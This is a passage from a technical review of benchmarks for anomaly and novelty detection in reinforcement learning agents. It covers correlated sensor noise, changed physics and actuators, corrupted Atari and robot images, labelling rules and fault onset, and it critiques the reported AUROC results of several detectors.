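| ARNS CartPole | 2-step | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| ARNS Reacher | 1-step | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| ARNS Reacher | 2-step | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

PEDM averaged 0.59 over all 18 ARNO settings and 0.57 over the 12 ARNS settings, while DEXTER averaged 0.83 and 0.70. Nasvytis and colleagues had predicted that detectors based on one-step prediction would do badly, and they did, except with 1-step noise on Reacher.

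### Why one-step prediction fails

The following calculation is this report's own, not a result from Nasvytis and colleagues. Suppose the noise always has a variance of 1. With white noise, successive values are independent, so their difference has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. With a correlation of 0.95 between successive values, the variance of the difference is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.95 = 0.10, one twentieth as much. Readings with correlated noise are just as wrong on average, but they change more smoothly.

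To keep the variance at 1, the tester must make the innovations smaller. The noise carries over 0.95² = 0.9025 of its variance from the previous step, so the innovation can contribute only 0.0975, which means a standard deviation of about 0.31. If the innovations had a variance of 1, the variance of the noise would rise to 1/0.0975, about 10, and the detector would be responding to stronger noise. Nasvytis and colleagues state that the magnitude stays constant, but they use the same ε(t) in their formulas for all three kinds of noise, so anyone rebuilding the test from the paper should multiply the innovations by 0.31.

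| Noise with variance 1 | White | 1-step, 0.95 | 2-step, 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the innovations | 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Variance of the change from one step to the next | 2.00 | 0.10 | 2.00 |
| Variance of the average over ten steps | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.46 |

A simple detector might predict each reading by adding the expected movement to the last one. Its error is then the change in the noise between readings, so under 1-step correlation the typical error drops from 1.41 to 0.32 at the onset. The altered steps look less anomalous than the clean ones, and for normally distributed noise the AUROC would be about 0.14.

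A trained network does not have to rely so heavily on the last reading. In ARTS the clean data are white noise, where the last value gives no information about the next, so the best prediction is always the average. The error is then the noise itself, which has a variance of 1 both before and after the onset, so the AUROC should be 0.5, and PEDM scored 0.51. If the innovations had kept their full size, the same reasoning would give an AUROC of about 0.81, so PEDM's score suggests that the experiment did hold the variance constant.

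Under 2-step correlation, neighbouring noise values remain unrelated, so the one-step prediction errors they cause stay the same size regardless of how the network weighs the last reading. ARNS also leaves the size of these errors unchanged. The agent receives the true state, and each prediction is off by the effect of one hidden noise value, whose variance does not change at the onset. Only the relation between successive errors changes, and a detector that scores each step separately does not measure this relation.

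### The Reacher exception

On Reacher, a simulated robot arm, PEDM scored 0.81, 0.84 and 0.87 as the 1-step noise grew stronger, but only 0.50 or 0.51 under 2-step noise. The calculation suggests that PEDM's errors may have shrunk after the onset of 1-step noise. Nasvytis and colleagues report either the AUROC or 1 minus the AUROC, whichever is larger, so a detector with shrinking errors and a true AUROC of 0.14 would appear in their table as 0.86. The same detector would score about 0.5 under 2-step noise, as PEDM did.

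However, PEDM combined with CUSUM raised alarms 18 to 21 steps after the onset in these same Reacher settings. CUSUM as described only adds up scores above the normal average, so shrinking errors should never have triggered it. Either the errors on Reacher rose for some other reason, or the program also counted low scores. A plot of PEDM's scores around the onset would show which explanation is right.

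Reporting the larger value means that no detector can score below 0.5, so random variation pushes the average AUROC of a useless detector slightly above chance. It also gives a detector credit when its anomaly score drops under a fault, although a deployed alarm that responds only to high scores would miss that fault. A tester should report the ordinary AUROC and point out when it falls well below 0.5.

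### DEEDEE without an autocorrelation feature

Aljaafari and colleagues write that DEEDEE beat DEXTER in 7 of 12 ARNO settings and 10 of 12 ARNS settings, but their ARNO table shows six wins and one tie. They also write that DEEDEE beat PEDM in all 12 ARNO settings, but on Reacher with strong 1-step noise PEDM scored 0.87 and DEEDEE 0.82. The older detectors' scores match the 2024 scores to two decimals, so they were probably reused, and DEEDEE may have run on different episodes. Different episodes would less easily explain DEEDEE's large leads, such as 0.87 against 0.51 on ARNS Reacher with medium 1-step noise.

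Aljaafari and colleagues do not explain how DEEDEE can detect correlated noise when neither of its two statistics measures autocorrelation. The likely reason is that one statistic is the average of the last ten readings. White noise largely cancels out over ten steps but correlated noise does not, so the variance of the average in the noise table rises from 0.10 under white noise to 0.85 under 1-step correlation and 0.46 under 2-step correlation. The other statistic compares the newest reading with the earlier ones in the window, and correlated noise brings these closer together. When Aljaafari and colleagues removed this second statistic, the average alone still scored between 0.80 and 0.87 on ARNO CartPole.

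## Changing the physics and the actuators

When gravity changes or a motor weakens, the readings stay true, so a detector has no false number to find.

In the table below, s is the current state, a is the action the policy commands, and f(s, a) is the next state under the normal dynamics.

| Change | Next state after the onset |
|---|---|
| New constant (gravity, mass, length) | the equations of f with a new value in them |
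| External force | the equations of f with an extra push on one part of the body |
| Action factor | f(s, c × a), with a constant c |
| Action offset | f(s, a + c) |
| Action noise | f(s, a + e), where e is a fresh random draw at every step |
| Stuck actuator | f(s, h), where h is an action that the actuator keeps repeating |
| Multiplied increments | s + k × (f(s, a) − s), with a constant k |
| Action-conditioned change | multiplied increments, but only when a is one particular action |

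### What the suites change, and by how much

The size of the changes varies widely between benchmarks. Danesh and Fern keep CartPole's gravity between 9 and 11, where 9.8 is normal. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro vary gravity, the two masses, the pole's length and the strength of the push one at a time, from a tenth to ten times normal, which makes 90 altered versions of CartPole. For Pendulum, in which a motor swings up a pole, they use a range of a twentieth to twenty times normal and also vary the motor's maximum torque. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) sets the constants at random, with CartPole's gravity anywhere from 0.1 to 50 and the joint torques of Ant, a four-legged robot, from 0.5 to 1.5 times normal. These ranges include the normal value, so some draws barely alter the task.

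Haider and colleagues use five perturbations: body mass, external force, action factor, action offset and action noise. Minor perturbations change the original values by 1%, and severe ones by up to 100%. The external force is a weak or strong push on the pole in CartPole, the front foot in HalfCheetah, and the forearm in the robot-arm tasks Reacher and Pusher. They chose severe values that visibly affected the policy without breaking it completely.

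Danesh and Fern create "wind" by swapping the agent's actions or adding an offset to them, which makes it an actuator fault rather than the force on the body that the label suggests. Their swap also requires a do-nothing action, which Gymnasium's CartPole does not have, so it is unclear what wind does there. Prashant and colleagues instead use LunarLander's built-in wind setting, which does push the craft, so two results for "wind" can concern different faults.

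The "dynamics scaling" fault in OOD-RL-Bench has a similar problem. Mittag and colleagues multiply the change in the lander's state over one step by 1 + 1.5 × severity and write the result back into the simulator. They describe this as a sudden change in effective mass, friction or motor strength. At severity 0.8, where PEDM reached an AUROC of 0.93, the factor is 2.2. But a heavier lander would still change its height by its speed times the elapsed time. Under dynamics scaling it moves more than twice that far, so its change in height doesn't match its speed. A detector could catch this mismatch without any model of engines or mass, so the 0.93 may overstate how well PEDM would detect a real change of payload.

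Their stuck actuator repeats a held action on some steps, or on every step at severity 1. Even at severity 1, a step is normal if the policy's own action matches the held one.

A tester can start from ready-made wrappers, such as stable-worldmodel's *Classic-control envs from Gymnasium with physics and visual factor variations*. These choose new constants when an episode is reset, so they suit comparisons of whole episodes but not changes partway through. To change gravity at step 80 of CartPole, the tester can assign a new value during the run, because the program uses the current value at every step. Changing masses and lengths takes more care because the standard program also stores the total mass and the product of the pole's mass and length as separate numbers, so changing only the pole's mass leaves both at their old values.

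### Gravity in CartPole

The standard CartPole equations show how small a physics change can be in the data. MTEnv, a library of tasks with adjustable physics, contains a copy of the code. It computes the pole's angular acceleration as

(g sin θ − cos θ × (F + m l ω² sin θ) / M) / (l × (4/3 − m cos² θ / M))

Here g is gravity, θ the tilt, ω the angular velocity and F the push, which is 10 to the right or −10 to the left. The pole's mass m is 0.1 and the total mass M is 1.1. The length l is 0.5, which is half the pole's length, according to a copy of the code at the University of Leoben.

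Gravity appears only in the term g sin θ. Raising it from 9.8 to 11, an increase of 12%, adds 1.2 × sin θ to the top of the fraction, or 0.060 at a tilt of 0.05 radians (2.9 degrees). Dividing by the bottom of the fraction, 0.621, gives an extra angular acceleration of 0.097 radians per second squared. Over one step of 0.02 seconds, the pole's angular velocity changes by an extra 0.0019 radians per second. When the pole is exactly upright, sin θ is zero and the new gravity has no effect.

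The same equation gives most of the other values in this table. The last row is the noise that Danesh and Fern add to a CartPole reading, assuming that the reading is the angular velocity.

| Cause | Effect on the reported angular velocity in one step (radians per second) |
|---|---|
| Gravity 11, pole upright | 0 |
| Gravity 11, tilt of 0.05 radians | 0.0019 |
| Gravity 11, tilt of 12 degrees, where the episode ends | 0.0080 |
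| A push 10% weaker than normal | 0.029 |
| Gravity 98, tilt of 0.05 radians | 0.14 |
| A normal push | 0.29 |
| Sensor noise, one standard deviation | 2 |

When the pole is tilted 0.05 radians, the sensor noise is about a thousand times as large as the effect of the new gravity. CartPole's physics contains no randomness, so an exact model would reveal the change at the first step where the pole is tilted. But a 1% error in a learned model's estimate of a push puts its prediction off by 0.003 radians per second, which is enough to hide the change. The policy also makes the change harder to detect by keeping the pole close to upright, where gravity has the least effect.

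The small errors follow a pattern because extra gravity always pulls the pole further toward the side it is leaning to, which gives the prediction error the same sign as the tilt. A detector could probably find the change by multiplying the error by the tilt and adding up the products over many steps. A detector that scores only the size of the error at each step can't use this pattern.

At a very strong gravity of 98, however, a push can no longer turn a resting pole back once it leans more than about 5 degrees, well inside the 12-degree limit. Under normal gravity, that angle is 43 degrees. Even so, an ensemble detector that Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro tested at this setting averaged an AUROC of only 0.77 over five trials. The detector measured how much the networks' estimates of each action's value differed and did not predict the next state.

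### Changes that depend on the action

Some physical changes have no effect until the agent takes a particular action. A lander whose mass suddenly doubles falls exactly as before, because gravity accelerates all masses equally. The extra mass becomes detectable only when an engine fires and the lander accelerates less than it used to.

The main-engine fault of Mittag and colleagues is of this kind because it scales the dynamics only when the policy commands that engine. The example below uses invented vertical speeds and a factor of 2.2.

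| Step | Command | Expected change in speed | Actual change | Error | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 166 | None | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0 | 1 |
| 167 | Left engine | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0 | 1 |
| 168 | None | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0 | 1 |
| 169 | Main engine | +0.05 | +0.11 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 170 | None | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0 | 1 |

For the first three steps, the altered simulator behaves exactly like the normal one, so no detector could tell them apart. At step 169, a detector that receives actions as well as states can detect that the engine had too much effect. One that receives only states may miss the change, because the speed is ordinary and occurs only a little earlier than usual. At step 170, the physics is normal again.

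PEDM did best on this fault, with an AUROC of 0.64, but its alarm did not go off in any of the 20 runs. The AUROC may understate how well PEDM detects the fault, which acts only when the main engine fires. Suppose the engine fires on a share p of the altered steps, and a detector recognises all of those but has no information on the others. Its AUROC is then p + (1 − p)/2, which is about 0.64 when p is 27%. A tester should therefore log when the fault was acting, report a separate AUROC for those steps, and count the delay from the first of them as well as from the onset.

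### The gap between physics and sensor faults

Danesh and Fern ran the same four prediction models on both kinds of fault. These are the average AUROCs:

| Environment | Sensor faults | Physics and body faults | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 0.948 | 0.832 | 0.116 |
| CartPole | 0.928 | 0.808 | 0.120 |
| LunarLander | 0.922 | 0.799 | 0.123 |
| Ant | 0.958 | 0.772 | 0.186 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.935 | 0.805 | 0.130 |
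| Hopper | 0.948 | 0.787 | 0.160 |
| Walker2D | 0.926 | 0.805 | 0.121 |

They write that each model also did worse on the physics faults in every environment, but their figures contain two exceptions. In Acrobot, the random forest, the simplest of the four models, scored 0.81 on physics faults and 0.79 on sensor faults. In Walker2D, the main recurrent network scored 0.87 on physics faults and 0.74 on sensor faults. The Walker2D sensor scores appear to be listed in reverse order, since the random forest is nearly perfect there but comes last in all the other environments. Such a mix-up would not change the average.

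The detectors did worse on the physics faults than on the sensor faults, even though the physics faults reduced the agents' reward more.

The sizes of the faults probably explain part of the gap. Danesh and Fern did not match the two groups by size, and the CartPole calculation shows how much they can differ. A sensor fault that adds noise of 0.002 radians per second to the angular velocity would be about as hard to detect as the strongest gravity they tested.

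Their detectors also received only observations, not actions. Without the action, a model has to infer from the state which way the agent will push, and it can confuse a weak motor with a different decision. When Haider and colleagues gave a nearest-neighbour detector each state together with the action and the next state, its AUROC on severe CartPole perturbations rose from 0.49 to 0.65. On HalfCheetah, the AUROC rose only from 0.92 to 0.93, so adding the action does not always help much. They also ran Danesh and Fern's recurrent network on the severe perturbations, and it scored between 0.42 and 0.67, far below its results on Danesh and Fern's own suite. Some of that gap may be due to the implementation, because they could not reproduce the original results on the sensor faults either.

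The gap is therefore good evidence about these faults and detectors, but weaker evidence about physics faults in general. The two groups overlap in OOD-RL-Bench, where the best detector scored 0.93 on dynamics scaling and 0.70 on delayed observations.

Danesh and Fern's code page, *Anomalous RL Environments*, describes only the four sensor faults. So does a shorter workshop version of their paper, which may be why Haider and colleagues thought the suite had no physics faults.

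### Whether a harmless change counts

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should raise an alarm when the physics changes but the agent still succeeds. For example, gravity might rise to 11 at step 80 while the agent still balances the pole for all 500 steps.

Prashant and colleagues call a transition out of distribution if its probability differs from the one in training. Gravity of 11 counts, and so would 9.81. Taken literally, the definition applies to each transition separately, so the main-engine fault would get a label of 1 only when the engine fires. They also count states that the agent rarely met in training as out of distribution, such as very high speeds in LunarLander, even in an unchanged environment, so a clean run could contain anomalous steps.

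Prashant and colleagues pair this definition with a detector made of five conditional variational autoencoders, networks that compress and rebuild the next state given the current one. They run the agent in the training environment, sort the rebuilding errors from smallest to largest, and set the threshold a fraction δ of the way up the list. The detector flags a step if all five errors reach the threshold. The researchers say this guarantees that it flags a share 1 − δ of the anomalous transitions.

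The guarantee is weak because it does not limit false alarms. With δ = 0.05, the threshold lies below 95% of the clean errors. A single network would therefore flag at least 95% of anomalous steps, as long as their errors were no smaller than clean ones, but also 95% of clean steps. If a change in gravity were too small to affect the errors, the guarantee would still hold, but the alarm would be as likely on clean steps as on changed ones. Prashant and colleagues concede that the false alarm rate is high and use five networks to reduce it, but requiring all five to agree also reduces the share of anomalies flagged. Their experiments report an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.86 for changed constants. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so these results do not test the guarantee.

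Haider and colleagues take the opposite view. If a perturbation is minor, they expect the policy to perform as usual and do not expect an alarm. If it is severe, they expect the policy to suffer and the detector to respond. Their averages over the five perturbations were:

| | CartPole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: change in reward | 0% | 0% | −1% | −1% |
| Minor: AUROC of PEDM | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
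| Severe: change in reward | −2% | −15% | −9% | 12% |
| Severe: AUROC of PEDM | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

(The 12% for Reacher is probably a loss. Rewards in that task are negative, so a larger number means a worse result.)

The table seems to support Haider and colleagues' view that only harmful changes count, since PEDM ignores the minor changes and catches the severe ones. But PEDM had its best result in CartPole, where the agent coped with the severe changes. On their view, most of those detections should be false alarms. They treat the result as a success because they label every step after the onset as anomalous at both levels. In practice, their labels follow the size of the injected change, and they consider harm only when excusing the low scores on minor changes. They acknowledge that a drastic change to the environment can leave the reward unaffected, but set such cases aside.

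Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro keep only the versions in which the agent fails, so their test does not show whether a detector would have raised an alarm about a change that the agent can handle.

The choice can decide which detector scores better. For example, a test might have 100 clean runs, 50 runs with a change that the policy copes with, and 50 with a change that harms it. Detector A responds to almost any change and raises an alarm in 5 of the clean runs, 40 of the runs with a harmless change and 45 of the runs with a harmful one. Detector B responds mainly to harmful changes, and its counts are 5, 5 and 45. The false alarm rates below are shares of runs.

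| Labelling rule | A: detected | A: false alarms | B: detected | B: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every change counts | 85% | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| Only harmful changes count | 90% | 30% | 90% | 7% |
| Harmless changes left out | 90% | 5% | 90% | 5% |

A wins under the first rule and B under the second, while the third cannot separate them.

If every change counts as an anomaly, the tester already knows the labels, and they are the same for every policy. Detectors also get credit for early warnings. When Haider and colleagues gradually increased the force on Reacher's arm, PEDM detected the change well while the loss of reward was still small, which they consider a strength. But no real machine matches its simulator exactly, so every step after deployment would count as anomalous. Prashant and colleagues expect some such differences, and say that the purpose is to halt systems that perform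 significantly differently than in training. That purpose is closer to Haider and colleagues' view than to Prashant and colleagues' own definition.

Labelling by harm matches what an operator cares about, but it is hard to label individual steps this way. Reward losses usually show up over a whole episode, and the tester must decide how large a loss counts as harm and when the harm began. The same fault can also be harmless for one policy and harmful for another.

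The safest course is probably to keep labels that start at the onset, measure the reward with and without the fault using the same seeds, and report results separately for changes the policy copes with and changes that harm it. OOD-RL-Bench already records the rewards of each faulty run and its clean counterpart for its online faults, so this would need no extra simulation for those faults.

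## Altering the images that an agent sees

An agent that plays from images receives thousands of pixel values at each step, and these usually differ from the frame the simulator drew. The processing between the simulator and the agent can weaken, delay or remove an injected change.

### From the game's frame to the network's input

For Atari games, a program usually converts each colour frame of 210 × 160 pixels to greyscale, shrinks it to 84 × 84, and stacks it with the three frames before it. A single frame of Pong shows where the ball is, and the stack also shows which way it is moving. Many setups repeat each action for four game frames, so the agent's step 100 is roughly frame 400. Zollicoffer and colleagues note that they give onsets in steps, not frames.

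Greyscale conversion can hide a colour change completely. If a red car turns green but keeps the same brightness, the network's input stays the same, so no detector that reads this input can pick up the change.

Conversion also weakens noise. If the program shrinks frames by averaging, each pixel in the smaller frame combines about 4.8 original pixels, which divides the standard deviation of independent noise by about 2.2. Mixing the three colour channels multiplies it by about 0.67. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a standard deviation of 0.38 in the original frame therefore falls to about 0.12 in the network's input. Two suites with the same noise setting can differ threefold in the noise that reaches the network if one adds it before conversion and the other after.

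Frame stacking spreads a change over several steps. In this example, the fault begins at step 80, each number is the step at which the simulator drew that frame, and an asterisk marks an altered frame.

| Step | Stack with altered frames | Stack with a frozen camera |
|---|---|---|
| 79 | 76, 77, 78, 79 | 76, 77, 78, 79 |
| 80 | 77, 78, 79, 80* | 77, 78, 79, 79 |
| 81 | 78, 79, 80*, 81* | 78, 79, 79, 79 |
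| 82 | 79, 80*, 81*, 82* | 79, 79, 79, 79 |
| 83 | 80*, 81*, 82*, 83* | 79, 79, 79, 79 |

If the tester alters each frame before stacking, the altered frames take four steps to fill the input, so a detector that scores the whole stack may react gradually even to a sudden fault. If the tester instead adds fresh noise to the finished stack, all four frames change at once and the same frame carries different noise each time the agent receives it, which does not happen when a camera fails.

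With the frozen camera, all four frames in the stack are identical by step 82, and the ball appears to stand still. Each frame is a real image from the game, so the freeze can't be detected by scoring frames individually, but a detector that scores the whole stack can pick up the missing motion.

Some agents don't stack frames. DreamerV2, which Zollicoffer and colleagues use, takes one image at a time and keeps a learned summary of the past. The first altered image is therefore the agent's entire image input for that step, while the summary still comes from clean frames.

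### Noise and blur in Pong

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro altered Pong with a ready-made package of image corruptions, each at five strengths. Gaussian noise adds a random number to every pixel. Impulse noise turns between 3% and 27% of the pixels black or white. Motion blur smears the image at a random angle. Pixelation shrinks the image to between 60% and 25% of its width and height, then enlarges it again.

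They tested two detectors, both of which measure how uncertain the agent is about the value of each action. The ensemble is the one they also ran on CartPole, which scores the disagreement between several networks. MC DropConnect runs the same input through one network several times, each time with different connections switched off at random, and scores the spread of the answers. These are the average AUROCs over five trials:

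| Corruption | Setting | MC DropConnect | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | standard deviation 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Impulse noise | 9% of pixels | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| | 17% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| | 27% | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Motion blur | third level of five | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| | fourth | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| | fifth | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Pixelation | shrunk to 40% | 0.59 | 0.82 |
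| | shrunk to 30% | 0.56 | 0.63 |

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro conclude that detection works especially well at higher levels of corruption. That is true of the two kinds of noise, but stronger blur and pixelation were harder to detect, possibly because they erase the ball. The networks' outputs may then agree because an empty court is familiar from the pauses between points.

They prefer the ensemble, whose best score was higher for each corruption, although MC DropConnect did better on the weaker noise. They also take the ensemble's stable results as a sign of reproducibility. Under pixelation, all five trials gave exactly 0.823 at one setting and 0.634 at the other. Pixelation involves no randomness, so the five trials probably replayed the same game. If so, they provide no more evidence than a single trial.

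### Random, adversarial and unfamiliar states

MDX is a detector that compares each state with clean ones. *A Distance-Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang et al., 2024) tests it on classical control tasks, Atari games and autonomous driving. An earlier version, *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), covers Atari games and explains the basic method. The method groups clean states by the action the policy takes in them and fits a normal distribution to each group. The score is based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a state lies from a group's average relative to the group's usual spread in that direction. A robust variant limits the influence of outliers on the fitted distributions.

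The 2021 version covers three kinds of outliers: random ones, such as noise; adversarial ones, which are small pixel edits chosen to make the policy take a wrong action; and out-of-distribution ones, such as a frame from another game. Noise and frames from other games should lie far from every group. An adversarial edit might be harder to detect because it could move a state from the "up" group into the middle of the "down" group, where the distance is small again. A suite should therefore report results for the three kinds separately, since an average could hide a failure to detect adversarial edits.

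### Changed rules and objects

Zollicoffer and colleagues kept the image sharp but changed the game. They trained DreamerV2 agents and recorded 300 episodes of each altered version.

Their main detector uses the agent's world model, a network that has learned to predict what comes next. At each step the model produces a compressed description of the present from the history and the new image together. It also produces one from the history alone. In a familiar game the two nearly agree, and the score is the gap between them, measured by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. With P for the full description, the alarm goes off when

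KL(P ‖ history only) > KL(P ‖ neither) − KL(P ‖ image only)

The right-hand side of the inequality is recomputed at every step, so the tester does not need to set a threshold. However, the derivation does not guarantee that the inequality fails only when there is a novelty. Zollicoffer and colleagues concede that it might also fail because of the mathematics of KL divergence alone.

They compare this "KL bound" with two detectors whose thresholds they tuned for each environment. One detector rebuilds an image from a description that includes the new image and another from a description that doesn't, then averages the pixel differences between the two. The other is Danesh and Fern's recurrent network.

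| Game | Change | KL bound: delay in steps | KL bound: AUROC | Pixel difference: AUROC | Recurrent network: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | One arm stops working | 52.6 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Boxing | Players swap places visually | 0.0 | ≥ 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| Boxing | Players look identical | 0.0 | ≥ 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| Kangaroo | Agent jumps to another floor | 9.9 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
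| Kangaroo | Hardest difficulty | 0.0 | ≥ 0.99 | ≥ 0.99 | ≥ 0.99 |
| Kangaroo | Monkeys disappear | 1.0 | ≥ 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Freeway | Cars become invisible | 0.0 | ≥ 0.99 | ≥ 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Freeway | Cars turn black | 0.0 | ≥ 0.99 | ≥ 0.99 | ≥ 0.99 |
| Freeway | Cars freeze | 0.0 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| SeaQuest | Enemies disappear | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| SeaQuest | Gravity grows stronger | 45.8 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
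| SeaQuest | Unlimited oxygen | 0.0 | ≥ 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.70 |

The broken arm was the hardest change for the KL bound, even though its delay is counted only from the agent's first attempt to use that arm. An arm that fails to extend changes few pixels. The jump to another floor is described as a single event, after which the game continues by its usual rules from an ordinary position. If every later step is labeled 1, a detector loses points when it correctly scores those steps as normal.

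The results also depend on the world model. In Freeway, a version of the KL bound with a transformer world model scored only 0.68 to 0.88 and took 3 to 13 steps to respond.

A detector can also flag an unaltered image if the agent has never seen it. In a grid world with a door, the agent always walked from left to right, so its world model never learned what the back of the door looks like. In a test where the real novelty was a disabled goal, the KL bound reached an accuracy of 0.49, partly because it flagged the back of the door. When Zollicoffer and colleagues trained the agent from both sides of the map, accuracy rose to 0.91. Testers who use images should check whether the altered run takes the agent to ordinary places it rarely visited in training.

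### Breakout as 128 numbers

One of the six environments that Mittag and colleagues studied is a game with images, the version of Breakout from MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games. Each frame is a 10 × 10 grid with four layers of zeros and ones. The study stacks four frames, which gives 1,600 values, and compresses them to 128 numbers with a fixed random projection. Each of these numbers is a randomly weighted sum of all 1,600 values. Every detector receives the same 128 numbers.

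Their new detector, ACTI, fits one model that predicts the next state and another that works backward to the previous one. It scores how far the difference between their fits departs from its normal value at that step, averaged over 20 steps. The Lyapunov detector estimates how quickly neighbouring trajectories drift apart. On the four faults common to all six environments, the matched-time AUROCs were:

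| Detector | Breakout AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.909 | 0.897 to 0.921 |
| ACTI without the actions | 0.908 | 0.895 to 0.920 |
| Window statistics | 0.879 | 0.875 to 0.882 |
| DEXTER | 0.838 | 0.827 to 0.849 |
| PEDM | 0.805 | 0.795 to 0.815 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.797 | 0.788 to 0.806 |
| Lyapunov | 0.439 | 0.433 to 0.445 |

The Lyapunov detector gave altered steps lower scores than clean ones more often than not. ACTI might have failed too if it had used the plain difference between its two models. At middle severity, that difference scored 0.491, or 0.548 with the sign reversed. Measuring how far the difference was from normal, in either direction, scored 0.922. The faults apparently raise the difference in some cases and lower it in others.

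Delayed observations were hard to detect here as well. Nine of the 15 detectors scored 0.54 or less, ACTI scored 0.680, and DEXTER with a running sum scored highest, at 0.720.

The projection allows detectors designed for physical readings to run, but it also means none of them received an image. A convolutional network, which detects local patterns such as a ball, might do much better or worse on the original frames. After projection, one changed pixel shifts all 128 numbers slightly, so a detector cannot identify the change as local. Mittag and colleagues list using a single fixed projection as a limitation. MinAtar frames also have no shading, texture or camera angle, so the result does not show how the detectors would handle blur or changes in lighting.

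It is also not entirely clear that the sensor faults altered any pixels. According to the description of the dropout fault, clean values are rarely exactly zero. This fits the projected numbers but not the binary frames, which are mostly zeros. If the faults acted on the projected numbers, 0.909 measures how well ACTI detects damage to a compressed version of the image. Mittag and colleagues say that their dynamics faults act on Breakout only through its observations, so results on those faults are weak evidence about changes to the game's rules.

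### Labelling distractors

A task can stay the same after a large change to the pixels or become impossible after a tiny one. Pong provides simple examples of the three cases that a suite should distinguish. The pixel counts are approximate and are for the original 33,600-pixel frame.

| Change | Pixels altered | Effect on the task | Suggested label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The court turns from brown to blue | Over 30,000 | None | Visual change, task unaffected |
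| The ball becomes invisible | 8 | The agent cannot aim | Task affected, little visual change |
| Impulse noise at 27% | 9,000 | The ball is hard to find | Both |

If all three changes are simply labeled 1, a detector that measures pixel change gets two right and misses the one that matters most to the agent. Using two labels lets the tester report how often a detector responds to each kind of change, and readers can decide whether an alarm on the blue court is a detection or a false alarm.

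In Freeway, the KL bound and the pixel detector both had an AUROC of at least 0.99 when the cars turned black and when they became invisible. A black car still moves and knocks the player back, whereas an invisible one deprives the agent of information it needs. These scores are not evidence that either detector can tell the two changes apart.

A visual change can hurt a policy's performance without changing the task. A policy trained on a brown court may play badly on a blue one, although the ball moves as before. The tester can tell whether the task has changed by checking in the simulator whether the rules and the visible information needed to play are the same. Finding out whether the policy still performs well requires comparing rewards, as with physics faults. If the reward falls on the blue court, the change is irrelevant to the task but harmful to this agent, so an alarm is useful.

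The Distracting Control Suite adds visual distractors to simulated robot tasks, in the form of moving video backgrounds, altered colours and shifted cameras. It tests whether agents keep performing, so a tester would have to add an onset time and labels to use it for novelty detection. To measure the visual change, the tester can render the same simulator state with and without the distractors and average the pixel differences.

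### What a suite of heavy noise rewards

Pong's picture consists mostly of flat areas, so neighbouring pixels are nearly always equal. The weakest Gaussian noise in the Pong test, with a standard deviation of 0.08, makes neighbouring pixels differ by 0.09 on average. A program that averages these differences over the frame would separate noisy from clean frames almost perfectly, without any information about the ball, the score or the agent's actions. It would beat the ensemble, which scored 0.83 on noise almost five times as strong. The same program would be close to chance on frozen frames, because their neighbouring pixels differ by the same amount as in normal frames.

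The robot experiments by Zollicoffer and colleagues show that the choice of faults can reverse a ranking. The agents saw images of four simulated bodies, and each kind of change had eight versions. The averages below count "at least 0.99" as 0.99.

| Change | KL bound | Pixel difference | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the image | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Altered body, such as a longer thigh | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
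| More friction or joint damping | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.55 |

The recurrent network would rank first in a suite that tested only noise, because it scores each pixel's prediction error separately and noise disturbs every pixel at once. When changes to friction or damping altered only the movement and left each image looking normal, the network came last, with results close to chance.

Noise still belongs in a suite because cameras produce it, but weak noise is more informative than strong noise. The recurrent network's lead came from the weaker setting, a standard deviation of 5 on what is presumably the usual scale of 0 to 255. At 30, both it and the KL bound averaged 0.97. Running the neighbour-difference program alongside the real detectors takes almost no extra effort. If it detects a fault as well as they do, that fault is a poor test of whether they have learned how the game works.

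## Setting how suddenly and how strongly the change arrives

For any fault, the tester must also choose when it begins, whether it appears all at once or builds up gradually, and how large it gets. These settings can matter as much as the choice of fault. For one change to LunarLander's physics, PEDM's AUROC ranges from 0.61 to 0.93 depending only on severity.

### When the fault begins

The suites by Danesh and Fern and by Nasvytis and colleagues start each fault at a random step, while OOD-RL-Bench always starts it at step 166 of 500. In all three, the fault lasts until the episode ends.

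Randomizing the onset prevents a detector from exploiting a fixed onset without looking at the data. With a fixed onset, a program that raises a single alarm at step 166 of every run would have zero delay on every fault. On clean runs, it would raise a false alarm on only 0.2% of steps, though in every episode.

Even when the onset is random, the altered steps in an episode come after the clean ones. A detector that outputs only the step number as its score would therefore rank every altered step above every clean one in the same episode, giving an AUROC of 1.0 wherever the onset falls. Danesh and Fern compute the AUROC for each episode and average the results, so this detector would get a perfect score in their suite. Pooling the steps of many episodes with evenly spread onsets would still give it an AUROC of 0.83. A matched-time comparison, which compares altered and clean steps with the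 same step number, would lower it to 0.5.

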